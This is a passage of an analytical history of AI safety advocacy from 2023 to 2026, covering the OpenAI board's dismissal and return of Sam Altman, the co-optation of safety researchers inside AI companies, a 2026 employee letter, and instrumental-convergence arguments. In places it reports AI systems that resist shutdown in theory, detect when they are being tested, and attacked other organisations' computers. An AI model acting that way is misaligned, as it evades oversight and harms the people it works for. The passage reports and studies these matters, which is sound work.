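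Sincerity is a good answer to the charge of fear-mongering but a weaker one to the charge of regulatory capture, because people can honestly support a rule that also makes them richer. Anthropic supports limits on chip sales to China, for example, and these hold back its Chinese competitors whatever its motives. But it also supported a California law whose main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is unlikely to have backed that law to crush startups. Anthropic had a real conflict of interest, but Sacks had not shown that it was using fear as a commercial trick.

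### Why the politics turned

Some people blame the reversal on how quietly the advocates gained influence, arguing that politicians turned against them after finding out. (Ngo has a broader theory of such backlash.) Cruz's letter fits this explanation, since he used Politico's reporting against the Biden administration less than two months before the 2024 election. Yet much of his letter accuses the administration of censoring conservatives and planning to control what AI can say, and he would have had those complaints even if RAND had never been involved.

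The other explanation is that a Republican president would have repealed the order whoever had drafted it. In early December 2023, Trump promised to cancel it, about two weeks before Politico's report on RAND, though after its report on the fellows. The order was one of nearly 80 Biden orders and memoranda that he revoked in the same list. Britain also changed government, in July 2024, but Clifford advised both Sunak and his Labour successor, Keir Starmer, according to the New Statesman (2026). Labour ministers had become excited about economic growth and a possible £45 billion in public savings, which was reason enough to want something different from AI, whether or not they distrusted the old advisers.

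The change of government explains the order's repeal better than resentment of hidden influence does. If resentment had been the main cause, Republicans who knew about the funding network should have become more hostile, and officials should have removed the network's people even where they kept its policies. The available evidence is mostly against this. The Trump administration revoked the order but kept the testing institute and Christiano, and Banks introduced his chip bill nearly two years after Politico's first report. White House records of how staff chose which orders to revoke would help to settle the question, as would a comparison between Republicans who knew about the network and similar Republicans who didn't. The quiet placements probably mattered more later, when Sacks and the conservative press could use them as a story.

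Leicht suggests a more tactical reason for Sacks's hostility. Some powerful Republicans share the public's worries about jobs and children, so dismissing those worries would start a fight within the party. No Republican senators belonged to the AI safety movement, so it was safe to attack. Leicht also thinks the advocates had made mistakes, including hasty political alliances.

Leicht argues that advocates also lost their standing as neutral experts, which a friendlier government could not simply restore. In 2023, he says, politicians knew they were ignorant about AI and accepted advocates' warnings along with the neutral information they needed. By 2025 many politicians believed they understood the subject. They could also quickly look up which side an expert had taken in the fight over California's 2024 safety bill, so an adviser who had once seemed to be explaining a technology now looked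 like a lobbyist. Republicans associated safety policy with the Democrats and were willing to punish it, but the Democrats didn't care enough about it to defend it.

This explains the loss of trust even if nothing was kept secret. If advocates had published every grant and meeting, they would still have worked mainly with the Biden administration on its AI policy, and Republicans would have noticed. Openly recruiting Republican supporters before the order might have helped more, though it would have taken time that many advocates thought they didn't have.

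Leicht warned that renaming safety "security" would fool nobody unless the policies changed too. The institutes' survival suggests he was a little too pessimistic, at least about testing. A government that cares mainly about growth or military strength still wants to know what a new model can do, and Whittlestone recommends this kind of work because it serves both safety and the government's own goals. Such an overlap is much harder to find for a rule that would make a company delay its best product.

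## November 2023: the OpenAI board dismisses Sam Altman and loses

Biden's order left AI companies free to release a model even if their own tests had shown it to be dangerous. At OpenAI, the directors of a nonprofit had the authority to prevent such a release, and two of them came from the effective altruism movement. On 17 November 2023, eighteen days after Biden signed the order, the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later the directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to remove him gave up their seats.

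### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise capital. The nonprofit's board governed the whole organisation and, as Obsolete notes, owed its legal duty to "humanity" rather than to investors or employees. Its independent directors held no shares, so they could halt a profitable product without losing money themselves.

The directors' job was to stop the pursuit of profit from overriding the mission, but they couldn't build AI without investors and employees who stood to profit from it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and supplied computing power. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

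The board had six members. Three ran the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of CSET. Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, whose 2017 grant to OpenAI had come with a board seat.

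Sutskever testified about these events in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but hadn't thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors had left for various reasons. Until then, the board had little practical ability to use its formal power to dismiss its chief executive.

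### The complaints

Toner explained the decision in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. In October 2023 two executives told the directors that they couldn't trust him either. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He didn't send him the memo because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

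Toner's best-known example, that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, is one of her weaker ones. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* points out that nobody expected ChatGPT to become so popular, and that Altman's silence was clearly misconduct only if the board had told him to report such launches. Toner also said that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. A forum discussion, *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, quotes OpenAI's reply that it had put the fund in his name temporarily to get started quickly and that he had no personal investment in it, though one commenter still found this "very sketchy".

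For anyone worried about catastrophe, her most important charge was that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time, has since described a similar incident. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to Futurism. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had included this dispute in his memo on Murati's word alone. He never asked the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and in 2025 he still didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

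Murati and Sutskever now both run rival AI companies. But Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. This gave him a reason to protect the company's reputation, so his evidence against Altman is more credible than his criticism of his fellow directors.

### Five days

On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including the director of research. The reaction surprised Sutskever, who hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

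OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and didn't know which side had suggested it. He recalled that Toner had been the most supportive, and that the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles on Anthropic's side. He was describing these conversations from memory almost two years later.

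Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, but as interim chief executive she pushed to bring Altman back. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the directors resigned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. That is more than twice what Microsoft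 had invested in OpenAI.

On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor joined him as chair, along with the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Microsoft got a nonvoting observer. When OpenAI confirmed the arrangement, Altman told the staff that the company hadn't lost a single employee.

In a small concession to the departing directors, Altman had to stay off the new board while the law firm WilmerHale reviewed what had happened. He rejoined it in March 2024, when three new directors from business, law and philanthropy also joined.

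### Was it a safety coup?

Many people immediately blamed effective altruism. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if the dismissal was an effective altruist or AI safety "coup", the board had "just torched $80B of value" (quoted in Roberts 2023, *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*). Jaan Tallinn, the effective altruist donor who had once lent money to Alameda, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes".

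The board did have ties to the effective altruism movement. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, and Toner had worked for several of the movement's organisations. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reports that OpenAI had told a journalist in September that none of its directors were effective altruists. That statement was at best misleading. Toner's reported remark about destroying the company and her reported interest in a merger with Anthropic suggest that she cared more about the mission than about OpenAI's survival, as the nonprofit's directors were supposed to.

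But two effective altruists couldn't outvote the rest of a six-member board. They needed D'Angelo, who had only weak ties to the movement, and Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone long before the vote. Sutskever also feared advanced AI, but his memo was mainly about how Altman treated his executives. In Musk's trial, Toner attributed the decision to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026).

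WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published, the firm attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Taylor and Summers had chosen the firm, and the public has seen only the summary. But WilmerHale had no obvious reason to favor the old directors, and it found that their public statement had described their reasons accurately.

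The evidence since then mostly supports WilmerHale. Nobody has shown that the directors fired Altman to stop a particular model or slow the company down. But Toner's complaint about false safety information concerned both trust and safety, because directors need to be able to believe what the chief executive tells them about safety tests to judge whether a model is safe to release. She says the board's lack of trust in Altman made its job impossible. Someone with no interest in effective altruism could have reached the same conclusion, as D'Angelo apparently did.

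### Why the board gave way

On Friday the directors were deciding whether OpenAI should continue with or without Altman. By Monday, refusing to reinstate him meant that he and most of OpenAI's staff would go to Microsoft. If the staff left, the nonprofit would keep legal control of an organisation with hardly anyone in it, while the same people built the same kind of AI for a company with no duty to humanity. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us", as reported in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*.

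The offer also weakened the argument that destroying OpenAI could serve its mission. Destroying the company might have served the mission if OpenAI's work had stopped, but Microsoft had the money and computing power to continue that work.

An employee who resigned alone would have given up a good job and perhaps a profitable share sale. Microsoft's offer meant that employees who left together would lose much less. Toner said on The TED AI Show that people inside the company heard that either Altman would return at once with a board he had chosen, or the company would be destroyed. She said some employees wanted the money from the share sale, others loved their teams, and some who had suffered under Altman were too frightened of him to object. Altman may therefore have been less popular than the letter suggested. Nobody found out how many employees would have left, but the directors would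 have taken an enormous risk by waiting to see.

The case for taking board seats had assumed that an advocate present at a decisive moment might change the outcome. Toner and McCauley were present and helped remove Altman, but he returned within days. The board had the authority to choose a new chief executive, but it couldn't make employees work for that person. The trustees who help choose Anthropic's board could face the same difficulty.

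### Too much power, badly used power or too little

After Altman's return, Fortune (2023) reported criticism of a structure that let a nonprofit board remove the chief executive without consulting the largest investors. But investors had known about this structure when they put their money in. Earlier that month, Microsoft's president had argued that being a nonprofit made OpenAI more trustworthy than Meta.

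A better reason to deny the directors this power is that the people they were supposed to protect hadn't chosen them and couldn't remove them. The directors also published so little of their evidence that outsiders couldn't judge the decision. But the public hadn't chosen Altman either, and taking away the directors' power would have left him with even less supervision.

There is much more evidence that the board used its power badly. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer. It concluded that they had the authority to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. His memo had suggested that they talk to several named colleagues, but he couldn't remember anyone discussing whether to do so. One reader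 of Toner's account suggested that the board could have moved more slowly by opening an investigation, comparing Altman's written answers with the facts, and telling him exactly how to improve. If he didn't improve, it could have criticised him publicly before deciding whether to remove him.

Toner argues in the board's defence that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine it if he had suspected anything. This explains why the directors kept their plans secret before the vote, but not why they said so little afterwards. Nadella, whose company had invested $13 billion, couldn't get clear answers from them and called the affair "amateur city". The directors may have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, but without more of an explanation, the staff had little reason to take the board's side.

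Others think the board never had enough power to do its job. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that, in an interview that came up at the trial, Altman said the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. Obsolete similarly argues that the nonprofit structure couldn't withstand a charismatic founder backed by a company worth nearly $3 trillion.

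Better preparation might have changed the result. If the directors had secured Murati's support and given the staff some evidence on the first day, enough people might have stayed to keep OpenAI running. The company would still have depended on Microsoft for computing power, and the share sale would still have been in danger. An experienced board might have won, but even a small mistake could have defeated it.

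Sutskever drew a bleaker lesson, saying in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) will most likely be "very good with the way of power". He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get that position, though worth trying. He left OpenAI in May 2024, and many of its safety researchers also resigned that year.

### The nonprofit after 2025

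In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. State attorneys general had intervened, and the nonprofit kept formal control. Because the nonprofit can replace the company's directors, it can still force out a chief executive they support. Musk's lawsuit sought to undo the conversion but failed because he had filed it too late.

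A public benefit corporation's stated purpose may not restrain it much. BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* criticises the weak enforcement of these purposes under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are registered. OpenAI's nonprofit can also rely on the memorandum with California's attorney general, which recognises its safety committee's authority to halt releases. This gives the attorney general a reason to object if OpenAI ignores the committee.

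The committee's power may also be easier to use than the power to fire Altman was. Employees who would follow a popular leader to another company might accept a delay to one model, especially if the committee explained the danger. But a delay could cost employees a lot of money. By the 2026 trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times the valuation in the share sale that the directors had put at risk, and expected it to go public.

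## 2024 to 2026: whether insiders change the companies or the companies change them

Most advocates inside AI companies are employees, who cannot vote to dismiss the chief executive as OpenAI's directors could. They hope to make their employer more careful, but the job may also make them less worried, or less willing to act on their worries. Co-optation occurs when an institution absorbs its critics and changes their aims or conduct more than they change its own.

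### The Tennessee Valley

The American sociologist Philip Selznick made the term "co-optation" famous with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. He used it to mean bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence. Congress had created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, control floods and supply electricity in a poor part of the South, where powerful local people might have fought a new federal agency. Selznick applied the term to the TVA leaders' decision to hand much of their farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which were close to the Farm Bureau, an organisation of mostly better-off farmers.

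The TVA gained local support, but the colleges and their allies also changed the TVA. They steered its help towards more prosperous farmers and persuaded it to stop buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use. The outsiders in Selznick's own example got much of what they wanted because they had power that didn't depend on the TVA and could have turned the valley against it.

Selznick called this real sharing of power informal co-optation. He distinguished it from formal co-optation, in which outsiders get positions and share the blame for decisions that others still control. Later scholars have questioned his history. *Power Plays*, a reanalysis of the TVA's early years, gives more weight to conflict and "ruthless domination". The distinction is still useful for judging a safety job. An alignment researcher has no organization like the Farm Bureau behind her, but she has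 scarce skills and a good reputation that she can take elsewhere. How much a company will concede to keep her depends on how many colleagues would leave with her and what they would be free to say afterwards.

### How a job can change a critic

Selective hiring can make a company's staff less critical without anyone changing their mind. People who think it is wrong to build frontier AI mostly don't apply, and a company can turn away those who might cause trouble. Anthropic has the opposite problem because it hires so many people who are worried about AI risk. Carlsmith grants that this could lead to groupthink, make people in the field reluctant to criticise Anthropic, and expose too much talent to one company's mistakes. He still joined the company, while admitting that he was adding to the problem.

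Shares in the company give employees a reason to want its products released on time. A researcher who reports that a model is too dangerous to sell may be reducing his own wealth. Carlsmith points out that someone with influence over safety decisions can affect the value of his shares far more directly than an ordinary investor can. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing the shares fall, but refusing the shares would have been a better safeguard. One reader asked why he would take them at all, since his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe.

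Dependence on access has a less obvious effect. An adviser whom executives can stop inviting to meetings has a reason to choose her objections carefully. Leahy and Gabe thought this was one motive for the concealment they complained of, but that is hard to prove because there are also good reasons for restraint. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's warnings are unusually credible, and that it should therefore use its "crying danger" points wisely. That advice is sensible, but an employee who had lost his nerve would give it too.

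Friendship makes it harder to believe that colleagues are doing something terrible. When Carlsmith considered whether it could be right to work for a harmful company, he relied partly on his intuitions about people he knew in such jobs, including Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Ethan Perez. He also warned that people tend to absorb the opinions around them and that a company can become an echo chamber. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

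The meaning of safety can also shift gradually. An employee may find each change reasonable and end up defending a policy she would have rejected when she was hired. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Critics complained that Anthropic trained more dangerous models before defining some of the warning tests it had promised. They also said it had weakened its rules against the theft of model files by no longer covering employees with access to those files. Carlsmith hadn't examined these complaints closely and thought the changes might be reasonable.

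According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models are usually better at doing what users intend, and both companies hope such models will work out how to make their successors safe. If they are right, building stronger models is a form of safety work, and a safety researcher who accepts this argument has very little reason to object to building them.

### The departures of 2024

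OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in July 2023, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find within four years a way to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Alignment researchers need computing power for their experiments, and Transformer counts getting it among the main achievements of safety staff in the frontier labs.

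The promised 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so it would be only 2% of the total if that power later grew tenfold. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the 20%. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever could not ensure that OpenAI kept the promise, even though he was a co-founder and sat on the board when OpenAI made it.

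The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or mention that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements. Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement agreements too. Carlsmith thought this was bad, though he noted that Anthropic had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones.

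In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, "A Right to Warn". Six withheld their names, according to The Hill. They wrote that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies accountable. But confidentiality agreements, they said, let them raise concerns only with the companies. According to Engadget, they wanted the companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, promise not to retaliate against staff who raised safety concerns, support an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public, and allow open criticism.

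OpenAI's retreat over the agreements is one of the clearest changes worried employees have brought about. But it took a former employee willing to lose a fortune and a journalist willing to publish the story. If people still working at OpenAI had tried to achieve it through internal channels, they had not succeeded.

### Ten people in a careless company

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) argued for staying in a company that handles risk badly. He thought many safety plans assumed a responsible developer with a comfortable lead over its rivals. He thought it quite likely that the leader would be irresponsible, or that several companies would reach dangerous AI at around the same time and at least some of them would be careless.

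He imagined a company in a hurry that occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the danger that its own systems have the wrong aims. Ten of its employees do take it seriously, but they have little influence, and the company tolerates them only while that is easier than firing them. They might get 3% of its computing power. Their safety measures must use few resources and can't make other people's work harder, or the company will remove them.

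Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could still reduce the danger substantially. They could put basic safeguards in place, do research to make the company's systems more trustworthy, and collect concrete evidence that a system was dangerous, which might persuade managers to do more. People outside could help by developing methods that the ten could adopt with few resources. If the careless company was far ahead, safety-minded rivals might do more good by developing methods for the leader than by perfecting their own products. If several companies were equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own and leave general research to people elsewhere.

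This argument for joining an AI company is stronger than the usual one because it doesn't require the company to become responsible. The ten don't have to persuade the chief executive or be present at a dramatic decision. Unlike George, Williams's chemist, they also wouldn't be building the thing they object to.

Readers who knew such companies were less hopeful. One, whose experience was at Google, said there were "approximately zero useful things" the ten could do without making someone's work harder, though he later allowed that they might check records of the company's internal AI use afterwards. He expected them to get about 0.3% of the computing power, because ten people in a company with 1,000 researchers would start from 1% and managers would give them less for work that was less useful to the business. He still thought they could do worthwhile research with 0.3%. Supporters of the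 argument replied that the team could get more than its share because some requests would be obviously sensible, but one conceded that some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy" that few safety researchers have.

Other readers suggested ways a company could shut the ten out. It could keep teams from sharing information or refuse to publish embarrassing results. It could decide that people who worry about misalignment always cause trouble and stop hiring them. As AI takes over more of the work, a few trusted executives might be able to run the most dangerous project in secret.

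When a reader asked whether fewer safety staff should quit, Shlegeris said he usually advised people against leaving companies that had very few of them. He did not extend this advice to Anthropic, because it already had many people who would try to introduce reasonable safeguards and one more would add much less. But the companies that most need worried employees are probably the least pleasant for them to work at. Shlegeris said most of those he knew had left because they disliked working there and thought they could do better research elsewhere. If so, worried people will tend to gather at Anthropic, where, by his reasoning, each of them adds the least.

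### Carlsmith's reasons

Carlsmith needed a different justification, since Anthropic had plenty of safety staff when he joined in November 2025. He reasoned that he was especially well suited to help write the document on Claude's character. Although models might ignore it, he thought some could cause a catastrophe while following it, because a badly worded instruction can have terrible results even if a model obeys it. Carlsmith also wanted to see how frontier AI development worked after writing about it from a distance for years.

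He thought the good Anthropic did probably outweighed its contribution to the race, though he was less sure than he would have liked. A frontier company can study alarming behaviour in the newest models, share its evidence with governments, and support regulation that its rivals oppose. But he distrusted arguments that relied on Anthropic doing such things when they would seriously damage its business. This is a large concession, because slowing down or giving up a dangerous model could be very expensive.

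Some advocates think the priority should be restraining AI development, and that people can do this better from outside the companies, which will resist it. Carlsmith supported restraint too, but he wanted safety research to continue in case restraint failed or gained only a little time, and he thought a company could help by publishing evidence of danger. He accepted that his move to Anthropic might lead people to trust the company more than they should. He tried to limit this by writing that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction. He said it might one day need to drop out of the race alone, and wished he were more confident that it would.

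One reader called Carlsmith's essay "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" by someone who had concluded the opposite, and suggested that he could achieve more by campaigning for an international treaty. Another answered that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently. The first reader has a point, since Carlsmith states the objections more forcefully than most of his replies. But someone trying to excuse a comfortable choice would probably have left out most of the objections.

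Anthropic's communications staff saw the essay before he published it, and he agreed to keep them informally updated about his other writing on AI. He disclosed both arrangements, neither of which amounts to censorship, but recognised that informal pressure could also discourage an employee from speaking. He promised not to feel obliged to defend Anthropic, and to leave if he decided that joining had been a mistake.

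### Eleven hundred signatures

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that progress. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

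A copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 are from employees at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. Carlsmith and Coxon signed as Anthropic employees.

The letter had far more signatures than the 13 on "A Right to Warn", but signing it took less courage, because the 2024 signers were criticising their employers, while Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed the 2026 request. Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some may have feared their managers, and others may only have wanted to avoid attention.

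*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google signed the letter. Anthropic's share may be higher because of whom it hires, but its chief executive also signed, which made signing safe there. The figures don't show what employees who didn't sign thought of the letter, since some may never have seen it.

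Nate Soares of MIRI said the signers were "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, officials would close it, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement that began with the prospect of better commutes. This could be an example of the redefinition of safety, since staff who fear extinction wrote about "emerging risks". Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because it let people with different fears support the same request. Some signers were blunter in their own public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race", and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development.

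The letter may also have affected what the companies did. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to it. The companies were investigating incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations' computers, most notably those of the AI company Hugging Face. They would have had good reason to pause without the letter, so it is unclear how much credit the signers deserve. OpenAI said it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, a month after the letter.

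### Coxon leaves

Coxon resigned six weeks after signing, having worked at Anthropic for only four months. He gave up his unvested Anthropic shares but still owned shares in OpenAI. His warning could hardly have been meant to raise their value, because he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He left because he expected pressure to race to make companies cut corners, and because models were becoming harder to monitor and often detected when they were being tested. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had already become careless, but his three years in the industry make him a better source on what people there believed. In the post quoted by Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives': Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits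 over AI fears* (2026), he said many executives and senior researchers tried to "sound sensible" in the press but expressed fear in private.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in response that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, long service at an AI company does not generally make people less worried. But Marks also said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. A company may be able to get the same work from its employees without changing what they believe, so asking what they would refuse to do is a better way to judge co-optation than asking how likely they think extinction is.

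### Conversion or selection

Suppose all 100 safety researchers at a company privately favour a halt to frontier development, and five years later only 60 of its 100 safety researchers do. The drop could be due to conversion, if 40 people changed their minds, or selection, if 40 resigned and the company replaced them with people who had never wanted a halt. Counting opinions in the fifth year would not show which had happened, because the count would be 60 either way.

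The number of resignations doesn't show how many people a company has converted, because those who resign in protest are the ones it failed to convert. Loyal statements from those who stayed are also weak evidence, since some of them always agreed with the company and others are afraid to speak out. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee might have stayed silent only because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement.

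People's reasons for leaving are hard to classify even when they can speak freely. Readers of Shlegeris's essay disagreed about who had left in protest. One thought only one or two safety researchers had, while another counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion said that distrust of its leaders had been a significant factor in leaving, but its safety policies had not.

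Better evidence would come from surveying the same people repeatedly, from before they take the job until after they leave. An outside body would have to run the survey and keep the answers secret from employers. It should ask how dangerous people think AI is, and whether they would delay a profitable release or support a halt. It should also follow similar people who turned down job offers. If they became less worried about AI at the same rate as those who accepted, the job would probably not be the cause. Nobody appears to have published a study like this. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, but the survey did not follow the staff of AI companies over time.

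In the meantime, researchers could use existing records to check whether employees become more outspoken just after their shares vest, or whether former OpenAI staff began to criticise the company once it released them from their agreements. Carlsmith published his views in unusual detail before he joined Anthropic, so readers can compare them with what he writes later. A change would not prove that Anthropic had co-opted him, because he might have learned something true. He refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, and it would have been unreasonable to ask him to.

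None of this would show whether insiders change the companies. To judge that, outsiders would need records of which releases safety staff objected to, what the staff asked for, and what the company then did. If a company overruled nearly every objection that would have been expensive to accept, its safety staff had little power, however sincere they remained.

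## 2024 to 2026: whether the advocates resemble the AI they fear

Since at least 2008, AI safety researchers have argued that a capable AI would probably try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its designers wanted it to do. By 2024, the people worried about this had themselves gained a good deal of money, staff and access. Ngo, one of them, asked his colleagues to consider how that looked to outsiders.

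### Why most goals favour power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument about machines in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He imagined a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win games. It can't win while it is switched off, and more computing power would help it win more often. Unless its designers prevent it, the robot therefore has reasons to resist being switched off and to acquire more computers. It also has a reason to stop anyone changing its goal, because it would win fewer games with a different one.

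In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to something else. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same few instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their final goals intact, and gaining intelligence, technology and resources.

In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues proved mathematically that, in a large class of environments with suitable symmetries, the best policy for most goals is one that keeps more options open. The theorems generalize a simple counting argument. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is being shut down, and can choose any of the other three if it stays on. Shutdown comes first in a quarter of the possible preference orders, so the agent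 does better by staying on in the other three quarters.

The theorems don't prove that training an AI will give it such a goal, or that it will pursue any goal perfectly. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli covers agents that pursue their goals imperfectly, but Turner has warned readers against treating these results as strong evidence about the systems companies train. The theorems prove even less about people, who don't get their goals by random shuffling. The idea that carries over to people is that well-meaning and selfish agents have similar reasons to want power.

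### Ngo's three claims

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* in 2024. He first argued that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking, more so than most advocacy groups. He pointed to its fundraising and recruiting, its attempts to gain influence in governments and companies, and its efforts to keep research and model files from being released. He attributed this partly to consequentialism and partly to many advocates' belief that the rest of the world would act too late and that somebody needed a central plan. He said they also focused on elites with similar motives, partly because their movement was younger than environmentalism, for example, and its subject more abstract. Ngo offered no measurements, so the comparison with other groups is his impression.

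The second claim was that people resist anyone who seems to be gathering power, whatever reasons they give. Ngo's examples included attacks on billionaire philanthropy, journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy, and a movement for faster open-source AI. AI ethics researchers had also asked whose values the advocates meant AI to have. He thought such suspicion was useful, because people who want power can usually produce an argument for having it. He didn't advise avoiding all bad publicity, since trying to avoid it often does more harm than the publicity itself, but he warned that reputational damage builds up. The political reversal of 2025 looks like the backlash he described, although the change of government explains more of it.

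His third claim was that seeking power would become more of a gamble. If AI keeps growing in importance, money and positions acquired early will bring far more power later, but more people who are extremely good at power struggles will also compete for it. OpenAI's directors had already faced one such person in November 2023, when they fired Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days.

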